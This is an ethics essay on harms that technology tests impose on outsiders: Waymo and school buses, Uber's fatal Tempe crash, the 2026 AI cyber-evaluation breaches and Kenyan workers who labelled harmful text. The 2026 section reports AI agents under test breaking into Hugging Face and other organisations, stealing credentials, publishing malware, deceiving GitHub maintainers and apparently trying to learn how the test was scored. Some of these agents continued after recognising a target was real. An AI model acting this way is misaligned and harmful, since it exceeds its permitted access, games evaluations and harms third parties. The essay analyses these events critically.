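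Waymo's 24 violations in Austin were about 0.3% of the more than 7,000 that the district had issued. Its cars passed buses less often than human drivers did only if they made up more than about 0.3% of the traffic that met Austin's buses. This rough comparison assumes that both counts cover the same period.

An assistant chief of the district's police instead compared repeat citations, saying that about 98% of people who received one of these citations did not receive a second, whereas Waymo received 24. This is a fair criticism of how slowly the company learned, since a human driver usually changes her behaviour after one ticket. But it is a misleading measure of risk, because the same computer driver runs the whole fleet and meets far more buses than any one person does.

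The bus cameras could probably provide the rest of the human baseline. The NTSB used video to work out the order in which six vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. If researchers did the same for a large sample of stops, and also counted the vehicles that waited, they could calculate $q$ for human drivers and for Waymo on the same streets. Waymo would need to release records of its own encounters and violations by date and software version. To estimate $c$, researchers would need to know each vehicle's speed, its distance from the nearest child and whether it was ready to brake. Waiting for enough injuries to compare would take many years and defeat the purpose of preventing them.

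Even with all this data, the answer would depend on how one groups people. A child spends a few minutes a day getting on and off a bus, and may spend much longer walking along and crossing streets, where Waymo's cars seem to be far safer than human drivers. She could be safer over the whole day even if she were in more danger at the bus. Someone who assesses risk person by person might then find that no harm had been shifted. Whether the cars satisfy the European rule against making any category of road user worse off also depends on the category. On Waymo's figures, they easily satisfy it for pedestrians, but nobody can yet tell whether they do for children at school buses.

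## Tests of AI systems that harmed outsiders

Unlike the Waymo cars that drove past the school buses, which were already carrying paying passengers, the car that killed Elaine Herzberg was still being tested. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph. She was the first person killed by an automated test vehicle.

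A taxi ride benefits the passenger immediately, while a test mainly produces information that benefits the company and the product's eventual users, perhaps years later and in another city. Developers also run tests because they expect an unfinished system to fail, so people nearby are exposed to a system that its own makers do not yet trust. Herzberg had not agreed to that risk and stood to gain very little from the test.

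### The crash in Tempe

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, even if braking would make the crash less severe. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared for those 1.2 seconds, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

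Uber relied on the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Her phone records showed she was streaming a television show, and the car's video showed her looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause.

The investigators also found that Uber had made her distraction more likely and more dangerous. It had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did, and it had no effective measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber put a second person back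 in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and left the Volvo's safety systems available.

Uber could have taken all these precautions before the crash and still tested its cars. Whatever its reason for removing the second crew member, doing so saved the company a wage and put people on the street at greater risk, without adding to what anyone could learn from the test.

Arizona had no procedure for examining a company's safety plans before it tested on public roads, and still had none when the NTSB reported 20 months after the crash. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's actions as a contributing factor. She crossed outside a crosswalk, and drugs in her blood may have impaired her judgement. But pedestrians could be expected on this route. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and a count that June found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on that stretch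 in a day, though a concert nearby may have raised the figure.

### The backup driver and the "moral crumple zone"

The local prosecutor had worked with Uber, so he passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney of a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so nobody outside her office can check whether the decision was sound. She returned the case and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen.

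Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages, and that Uber deserved some of the blame for putting her in the car alone.

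*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had limited control over it. This protects the system and its designers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of an impact.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filter that started the accident.

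Vasquez fits the term less well than those operators do. They had misleading information, whereas she could watch the road and brake, and in the NTSB's view she probably had enough time to react. She was to blame for looking away, but a person who deserves blame can also take on some that belongs to others. Uber decided how many people would sit in the car, which safety systems would be on and how closely to supervise the driver, and no court ever ruled on those decisions.

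### Hugging Face, July 2026

In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their cyber evaluations had harmed outsiders, because the AI agents being tested had attacked real organisations. In these evaluations, an agent (a system that carries out a long task on its own) is supposed to try to break into computers set up for the purpose. Testers often switch off the safeguards that customers would encounter, to find out the most that the model can do.

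The first of these attacks to become public was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The company announced in its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, that an autonomous AI system had gained access to some of its internal datasets and to credentials for its services. It had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, and it still did not know who was responsible. Its staff worked around the clock to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. The company also brought in outside investigators, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

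On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI said the models had been looking for the solutions to the test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. On either account, Hugging Face suffered a break-in because the models were trying to score better on another company's test.

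Hugging Face was one of several victims. OpenAI found that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them to support the attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. One affected party was a customer of the hosting company Modal, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's technical report in August showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Those warnings make the harm harder to excuse than an accident nobody could have foreseen.

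Safeguards on commercial models made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack. When it tried to use these models for its analysis, they refused because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to run an openly available model on its own machines. OpenAI had reduced such refusals in the models that carried out the attack. The episode shows that a measure that protects most people can leave a particular victim less able to defend itself, though Hugging Face did not conclude that companies should remove the safeguards.

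OpenAI later helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to its restricted programme for cyber defenders. OpenAI's statement does not mention paying for the clean-up. Hugging Face's chief executive believed there had been no malicious intent, and it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

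### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. It examined 141,006 runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the damage:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It recognised in each run that the company was real, but carried on.
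- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, from which the model stole credentials that it used to go further into the company's systems.
- In another run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

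Anthropic had told the models that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The distinction matters for preventing similar incidents, but the three organisations' losses are the same either way.

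Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was helping them repair their systems. At least one victim had therefore gone about three months without a warning. Anthropic might not have looked when it did if Hugging Face had not noticed its own intruder. Anthropic had also told the registry about the malicious software, but its account does not mention the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the software.

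### The maintainers, and other cases

The third series of incidents happened at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests advanced AI systems. In late July, it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

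The agents created false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), they also tried to manipulate maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source software. The attempts failed, and the Institute knows of no real-world harm, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted in Willison (2026). The Institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

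A failed attempt still imposes a risk on others, and the maintainers lost some time and perhaps some trust in strangers who offer help. The Institute is also more at fault because the activity took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced on 21 July that agents under test had attacked Hugging Face.

In a similar case, one of Google's Gemini models entered protected systems of three real companies during a test that Irregular ran in May, according to the AI Incident Database. Google says the model stopped each time it identified the target as real, and that no harm resulted. Irregular also found a case involving an OpenAI model, Axios reports. When several companies use the same contractor, a weakness in its procedures can endanger outsiders in all their tests, much as one faulty software release affected Waymo's whole fleet.

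| Test | Who was affected | What they lost | When they learned of it | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Elaine Herzberg and her family | Her life | At once | A settlement with the family |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Hugging Face and holders of accounts on other services | Control of data and credentials; staff time | Hugging Face detected it; OpenAI named itself on 21 July | Help with the investigation and access to restricted models |
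| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Three organisations, and others whose systems ran the software | Control of data and credentials | Notified on 27 July, except one not yet reached by 30 July | Help with repairs |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Maintainers and other GitHub users | Time and trust; no known damage | After the Institute discovered it | Removal of what the agents had left |

The testers gained first in every case, because they learned something about their own systems or the ones they evaluate. The public, including the victims, may also gain if the results lead to better safeguards. Hugging Face has more reason than most companies to want to know what AI attackers can do, but it would have gained just as much from a test that attacked nobody.

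Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had judged each run separately, it could have dismissed the danger to outsiders as negligible, but the tests as a whole led to three break-ins. The Institute's rate was about one in 12, but it includes failed attempts and comes from a small set of runs, so it does not show that the Institute was less careful.

### What the rules of medical research would require

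Medicine has long experience of experiments that benefit mostly future patients. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki and the American rules on research with human subjects both require informed consent in most cases, and approval beforehand by a committee that can weigh the risks and refuse permission. These are the main protections and their nearest counterparts in AI testing:

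| In medical research | In AI testing |
|---|---|
| Participants consent and can withdraw | Staff and contractors agree to take part; outsiders do not |
| A committee approves the study before it begins | Mostly internal review; outside investigators came in after the 2026 incidents |
| Researchers report serious harm to the committee | Companies disclosed the incidents publicly, on their own schedule |
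| The Declaration requires compensation for injured participants | Ordinary liability law and private settlements |

Consent is the hardest of these to transfer. Uber could have asked its backup drivers, although their consent raises its own difficulties because they were working for pay. It could not have asked everyone who might cross a road in Tempe. American medical rules have a partial answer for emergency research, in which unconscious patients cannot consent. Researchers must first consult the community where the study will take place and disclose their plans publicly. If Uber had done the same in Tempe, someone might have pointed out that people cross at night where Herzberg did, although Uber still would not have had her permission.

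In cybersecurity, consent is easier to obtain. Professional testers get written permission from a system's owner before they attack it, and an AI company could do the same with organisations that volunteer as targets. The 2026 tests went wrong because the agents attacked organisations that nobody had asked for permission.

Independent review beforehand would be more practical. The NTSB recommended something similar when it urged Arizona to require companies to apply before testing automated vehicles, and to have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit. The European Union's AI Act goes further for certain high-risk systems. Providers who want to test them in real-world conditions need a public authority to approve their plan, and participants must normally give informed consent. But a cyber evaluation meant to stay inside a laboratory is not a real-world test in this sense,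 so it is not clear that those rules would have applied to it.

Medical research is a weaker model for protecting bystanders. The American rules cover people whom researchers interact with or whose private information they use. Someone who catches an infection from a participant is usually not a "subject", so researchers don't need her consent. In 2017 an expert panel advised researchers not to deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus yet, partly because the volunteers might infect sexual partners and, through them, unborn children. The volunteers could not consent to that risk on behalf of others.

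The same gap appeared in an earlier dispute over open-source software. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether it would pass review. The university's ethics board had decided that this was not research on humans. The maintainers disagreed, and in 2021 they barred the university from contributing. The Institute's agents also deceived maintainers, though nobody there intended it. A committee that looked only at planned participants would probably have overlooked those maintainers too.

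### Whether the need to test justifies the harm

The argument for testing is strong. An advanced model may have dangerous abilities that its developers do not know about. If they release it without testing, anyone who wants to attack a hospital or a bank can use it, and those victims will be outsiders as well. Developers can only choose suitable safeguards if they know what the model can do without them, which is why Anthropic switches some safeguards off for its evaluations. Testing protects outsiders, even if it occasionally harms some. A similar argument applies to testing driverless cars on public roads, since a company cannot find every fault by using a simulator, and human drivers keep killing people in the meantime.

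All this shows that testing is better than not testing. It does not show that a careless test is better than a careful one. Let $B$ be the harm that a test prevents and $T$ the harm it is expected to cause to outsiders. Suppose that a precaution reduces that second harm by $\Delta T$ but has a cost $C$, measured in the same units, which includes any delay and any loss of useful results. The net benefit of the test is

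$$B - T \quad \text{without the precaution, and} \quad B - C - (T - \Delta T) \quad \text{with it}$$

so the precaution is worth taking whenever $\Delta T > C$. The value of testing, $B$, has cancelled out. With invented figures, a test that prevents 100 units of harm and causes 5 has a net benefit of 95. If a precaution that costs 1 unit removes 4 of those 5, the net benefit rises to 98. A utilitarian would insist on the precaution even though she gives no extra weight to harm that falls on strangers, and anyone who does give it extra weight has a stronger reason.

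The testers' own accounts show that such precautions were available, so neither company can claim that the harm was an unavoidable part of finding out what its system could do. Anthropic lists several precautions that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, and thinks clearer instructions to the models might have been enough in some cases. Uber introduced its precautions within months of Herzberg's death.

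It is harder to decide whether to take a precaution that would spoil the test. If a model behaves differently in an artificial setting, an evaluation that is safe for outsiders may miss a capability that would later harm many more outsiders than a realistic test would. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and calls for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. In such cases $C$ could be large, and some remaining risk to outsiders may be justified.

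Even then, someone has to decide who bears the risk. Under Frick's ex ante contractualism, the tests would be acceptable if every outsider faced the same tiny risk and the benefit to each of safer AI outweighed it. But the risk was unequal. Hugging Face was a likelier target than a bakery because the agents inferred that it might hold the answers to their test, and people who walked along Uber's route were in more danger than future passengers in other states. Hansson would ask what these particular people received in return, and Herzberg received almost nothing.

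In *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, the shipowner had to pay for the damaged dock even though his crew had acted prudently. A similar rule could apply to the harm that remains. A company whose test was necessary and careful would still owe its victims the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and they would not have to prove negligence. The company would then have a financial reason to take the precautions that the argument for testing leaves out. The rule works for rebuilt servers and stolen data, but much less well for a death.

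### What changed afterwards

The companies first responded by stopping or slowing some of their work. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. Its post of 31 August also describes a pause of several weeks in the training environments it considered riskier. A machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes this more broadly as a temporary halt in training. OpenAI imposed stricter controls, which slowed its research, and withdrew the research prototype from use. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). These pauses put some of the burden of the incidents on the companies that had caused them, although the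 same companies still decided which models to release.

Both companies also promised to monitor their tests more closely. Anthropic extended this to its contractors and encouraged other laboratories to review their own records. It planned to give METR access to all the transcripts, while OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess its models' behaviour and publish their findings. These reviews are only partly independent, because the company under investigation chooses the reviewer and negotiates the terms. They also take place after the harm, whereas a medical ethics committee can prevent a study from starting.

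OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly as its review continued, but set no deadline in its statement. Early notice can help an organisation that has lost credentials more than later compensation, because the organisation can replace them before somebody else uses them. Anthropic took about three months to discover the earliest of its incidents. After identifying the incidents, it took three days, over a weekend, to contact the victims. A deadline that started at discovery would have shortened only the time taken to contact them.

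## Workers who read harmful text to make chatbots safer

Unlike Elaine Herzberg, the backup driver in Uber's car had agreed to take part in a test and was paid for it. AI companies make a similar bargain with the people they pay to read violent and sexual text so that their chatbots produce less of it. Users see fewer disturbing or dangerous answers, while the readers risk their mental health. The question is whether their agreement and pay justify that risk.

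### OpenAI's contract with Sama

GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, learned from hundreds of billions of words taken from the internet, and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. To build a program that could detect such text, OpenAI needed examples that people had labelled. From November 2021 it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi. Perrigo (2023) investigated the contract for Time magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, interviewing four of the workers and reading hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips.

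About three dozen people worked in three teams, which covered sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. One worker had recurring visions of a scene he had read, and all four said the work had scarred them mentally. The companies disputed much of their account:

| | Workers and documents | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | Sama: 70 |
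| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | Sama: $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said Sama repeatedly refused individual sessions | Sama: licensed therapists, individually or in groups, at any time |
| Limits on the work | Pressure to be more productive left little time for counselling | OpenAI: it set no targets, and understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty |

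The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker who labelled 250 in a shift had about two minutes for each, and one who labelled 70 had nearly eight. Even 70 could make for a heavy day, since at 1,000 words each they would be as long as a short novel.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said this also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The most junior workers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, presumably before tax, so even with the bonus these workers may have earned no more than a receptionist on that wage.

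In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI and delivered 1,400 sexual and violent images, some of which a billing document classed as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, there had been a miscommunication, and it had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, ending the labelling contract eight months early. Four employees said their managers gave another reason for the cancellation, an article in Time that month about Sama's Facebook moderators. Most of the labellers moved to other tasks without the bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling Sama that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

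### How the labels became a filter

OpenAI confirmed that Sama's work had contributed to a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. A detector of this kind usually works as follows:

1. A worker reads a passage and marks which categories it belongs to, such as violence or hate speech. A more senior worker checks the labels.
2. A model converts the passage into numbers and calculates a score $p$ between 0 and 1 for each category.
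3. A training program compares the score with the worker's label $y$, which is 1 if the passage belongs to the category and 0 if it does not. The penalty for a wrong score is

$$L = -\left[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

4. The program adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over all the passages. If a worker has labelled a passage violent, a score of 0.9 costs only 0.11, but a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.
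5. Engineers choose a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful text, but also blocks more harmless text, such as news reports about a murder.

OpenAI could use the detector to check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them, and to remove harmful passages from the data for later models.

The labels depend on human judgement, especially where the categories are unclear. One Sama worker read an explicit story in which a character is raped but later seems to take part willingly, and asked OpenAI whether to label it as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no answer. The worker had to read the story closely to notice the problem.

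Once engineers have trained the filter, it can check any number of messages without anyone rereading the passages used to train it. The benefit grows with the number of users while the workers' exposure stays the same, although new languages or new types of abuse may require workers to label more text. ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its release. A utilitarian could easily defend this trade, even if all three dozen workers suffered serious harm.

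### Evidence about the readers' health

Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who decide whether to remove posts from websites. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points worse on a 40-point scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

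The high response rate makes these figures more reliable than those from an earlier anonymous survey, which found moderate to severe distress in 34.6% of moderators. Moderators traumatised by their work may have been more likely to answer the earlier survey. But Spence and DeMarco questioned everyone only once and had no comparison group in other jobs, so they cannot tell how much of the distress the work caused.

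A study from the outsourcing company TaskUs is more reassuring. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 TaskUs moderators who had access to a resilience training programme. Secondary traumatic stress, which people can develop from witnessing others' suffering, did not rise significantly during their first 11 to 16 months, but burnout worsened slightly.

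Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey, and the researchers could not tell whether the others had left the company. If the most distressed people had resigned, the group would look healthier than it was. All the researchers worked for TaskUs. Everyone in the study had access to the training, so the researchers could not separate its effect from other influences. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically and pays moderators for the time they spend in sessions. At best, the results show that moderators can cope for about a year under those conditions.

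Psychiatric diagnoses are stronger evidence of illness than questionnaires. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes one moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder, which shows that the illness occurs but not how often. In December 2024, former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta in Kenya filed reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He had diagnosed the disorder in more than 140 of them. However, these people were already suing, and some had fled wars before they took the job, which could also have caused the disorder. In an earlier diagnosis from the same litigation, a psychiatrist attributed one moderator's insomnia to her changing hours of sleep, so her night shifts may have contributed more to it than what she watched.

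None of this evidence covers the team that labelled text for OpenAI. The labellers did the work for only a few months and only read text, whereas the Facebook moderators also watched videos. But OpenAI had the labellers read passages about sexual abuse, hatred and violence all day, while many moderators spend much of their time on spam.

### The Kenyan lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. A larger group sued in March 2023, after Sama announced it would stop moderating and lay off 260 people. The group accuses the companies of human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and harm to its members' mental health, and wants $1.6 billion in compensation. Meta argues that it did not employ them. Sama says it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama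 to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

The moderators won an interim ruling in June 2023 in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). Without a full trial, the judge found their work "inherently hazardous" and treated Meta as their principal employer. He suspended the redundancies and ordered Meta and Sama to provide proper medical and psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling".

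In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Meta could face trial in Kenya, but it rejected the orders to suspend the sackings and keep paying the moderators (TRT World, *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*). In April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). One petitioner said that the moderators had still not received any mental health care and that most of them were getting worse (quoted in allAfrica, *Kenya*). The case was before the court again on 19 October 2026, and the allegations have not yet been established (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026).

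The 2023 ruling also ordered a review of the law on health and safety in digital work. More than three years later, The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still asking for compensation for the workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

### When agreement is enough

OpenAI's use of labellers formally met the conditional version of the non-harm principle, because the labellers benefited from the work, consented to it and were compensated. If meeting those conditions is enough, the principle offers almost no protection to anyone who needs a job. Whether the labellers' consent justifies the risk depends on what they knew, what other options they had, whether they could stop and what care they could get afterwards.

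Several of the Facebook moderators say they accepted the job without knowing what it involved. Mahlet Yilma Lemma, who lived in Ethiopia, told the court she had applied to be a call centre agent in Nairobi. Her offer letter called her a "content moderator", a term she did not understand, and she travelled four days later. She learned what the work involved during training, which she says did not cover the work's possible effects on her mental health. Sama replied that recruits could refuse the job after the training, but by then Lemma had moved to another country. TaskUs says it explains the role before hiring anyone, so earlier disclosure is possible.

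The labellers who received an explicit-content bonus presumably knew that the text would be unpleasant, but they may not have known how it might affect their sleep or relationships a year later. Medical researchers have to explain such risks to their participants. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) notes that it is disputed whether people who label data count as research participants, and argues that including them would give them more protection. He reviewed papers from two large AI conferences and found that only 17.5% of those that collected data from people reported obtaining consent, though some of the others may have obtained it without reporting it.

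Poor alternatives do not by themselves invalidate consent. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it. Computer Weekly reports that outsourcing companies hire in Nairobi partly because it has high unemployment and many educated young people. Some of the Facebook moderators were in a worse position, because their permission to stay in Kenya depended on their jobs. An employer who knows this has more power over them, and so more reason to offer fair terms.

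Workers must be free to refuse individual tasks as well as to quit the job. OpenAI believed that Sama's workers could refuse any passage without a penalty. But Sama paid commission for speed and accuracy, so a worker who kept skipping the worst passages might have earned less. The Facebook moderators had signed confidentiality agreements, and one told the court that she could not discuss her work even with her family.

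Complaining can put everyone's job at risk. In February 2026, Swedish media reported that Kenyan workers were viewing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses to train AI. In April, Sama announced 1,108 layoffs because Meta had ended a contract. Sama's management has not linked the two events, but some employees blamed colleagues they thought had spoken to journalists, according to PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya*. A union can help because workers don't have to complain alone. In May 2023, more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta*.

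Care also has to continue after the job ends, because symptoms may persist. Sama promised a year of wellness support to the moderators it made redundant. But counselling alone may not be enough. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but not significantly less distress overall. A fund for psychiatric treatment, open to former workers for several years, would be closer to what the Kenyan court ordered.

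### Whether a better job can still be exploitative

The labellers themselves objected to losing the contract, which supports the argument that they were better off with it. Critics who persuade a company to withdraw may leave the workers poorer. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved.

The argument depends on the extra pay being worth more than the risk. Since most of the labellers later did other work for Sama without the $70 bonus, a rough estimate of their gain is $70 a month, or $280 over four months. Suppose the reading gave one worker in 20 depression that cost $5,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The expected cost to each worker would be $250, and the job would barely be worth taking. If it affected one worker in 10, the expected cost would be $500, and the bonus would be too small. The health studies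 are not precise enough to show which rate is closer to the truth, and the workers had even less information.

The arrangement might have been exploitative even if every worker gained from it. Suppose a boat owner finds a man adrift and demands the man's house in return for taking him ashore. The man agrees and is better off, but the owner has used his desperation to charge an unfair price. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called such deals mutually advantageous exploitation. He also saw a difficulty in condemning them. If OpenAI was free to hire nobody in Kenya, it is hard to see how hiring people there on terms that improved their lives could be worse.

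One answer is that OpenAI wanted the labels, so hiring nobody was not a serious option and the job should be compared with the same work on better terms. By the workers' figures, a junior labeller could take home at most $1.44 an hour. Doubling that would have raised the hourly rate OpenAI paid by about 12%, ignoring tax. This suggests that Sama and OpenAI could have afforded higher pay, fewer passages or better care without giving up the filter. It does not prove that either company took an unfair share, since Sama's costs are not public.

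### Labels produced by AI models

Developers can now have a language model label harmful passages using written definitions, and have people check only a sample. If a company had 50,000 passages and people checked 2% of them, they would read 1,000. This would greatly reduce the harm, but somebody would still have to read enough passages to find out whether the model's labels were right.

The remaining work could also be worse for whoever does it. A company would probably send people the passages that were difficult for the model, and a small specialist team might read little else. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators exposed daily reported more distress, but those exposed weekly or monthly scored about the same as those exposed less often. This is weak evidence for sharing the reading among more people so that nobody does it every day.

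Red-teamers are also exposed to harmful text. They try to make a model produce harmful output so that its developers can fix it, which means inventing disturbing requests and then reading and documenting the answers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares the mental health risks of this work to those of content moderation, and reports that four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience at a hacker convention in 2024 to "be kind to your red teams!" Developers need red-teamers whether people or AI write the labels, so AI labelling neither creates nor removes this risk. A red-teamer on a developer's own staff is probably better paid than a labeller in Nairobi and more able to refuse a task.

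AI labelling also takes away the income that made the work attractive. A company that wanted to treat its labellers fairly could use some of the money it saved to help them move to other jobs and to pay for treatment for those harmed by what they read.

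## The British test of tolerable risk

The Kenyan courts are still deciding what Meta and Sama owed their moderators, and they have no agreed figure for how much risk to a worker is too much. British regulators have had such figures for the risk of death for decades. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published a framework for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends that framework, in principle, to all hazards.

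A conventional safety case follows this framework. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely each accident is to kill someone, and argues that the remaining risk is low enough. If the argument is not good enough, HSE can reject the safety case or stop further work on the plant.

### Limits for one person and for many

The framework sorts risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons for keeping the activity. A risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually ask for more precautions unless reasonably practicable ones are available. People may tolerate a risk between the two limits in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, as long as the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and reviews it periodically.

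| Yearly risk of death for one person | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The upper limit on risk is ten times stricter for the public than for workers. Others impose the risk on the public "in the wider interest of society", while workers at least earn a wage from the activity that endangers them. By this standard, the backup driver of a test car could face ten times as much risk as a pedestrian on its route.

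HSE bases the upper limit on the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. It settled on a threshold by negotiation, although Nozick had found no principled one. The figures reflect international agreements about the activities that are hardest to control, and HSE calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense. They rarely make a difference in practice. For example, about 1 in 13,000 workers in agriculture and related trades died at work in 1999–2000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

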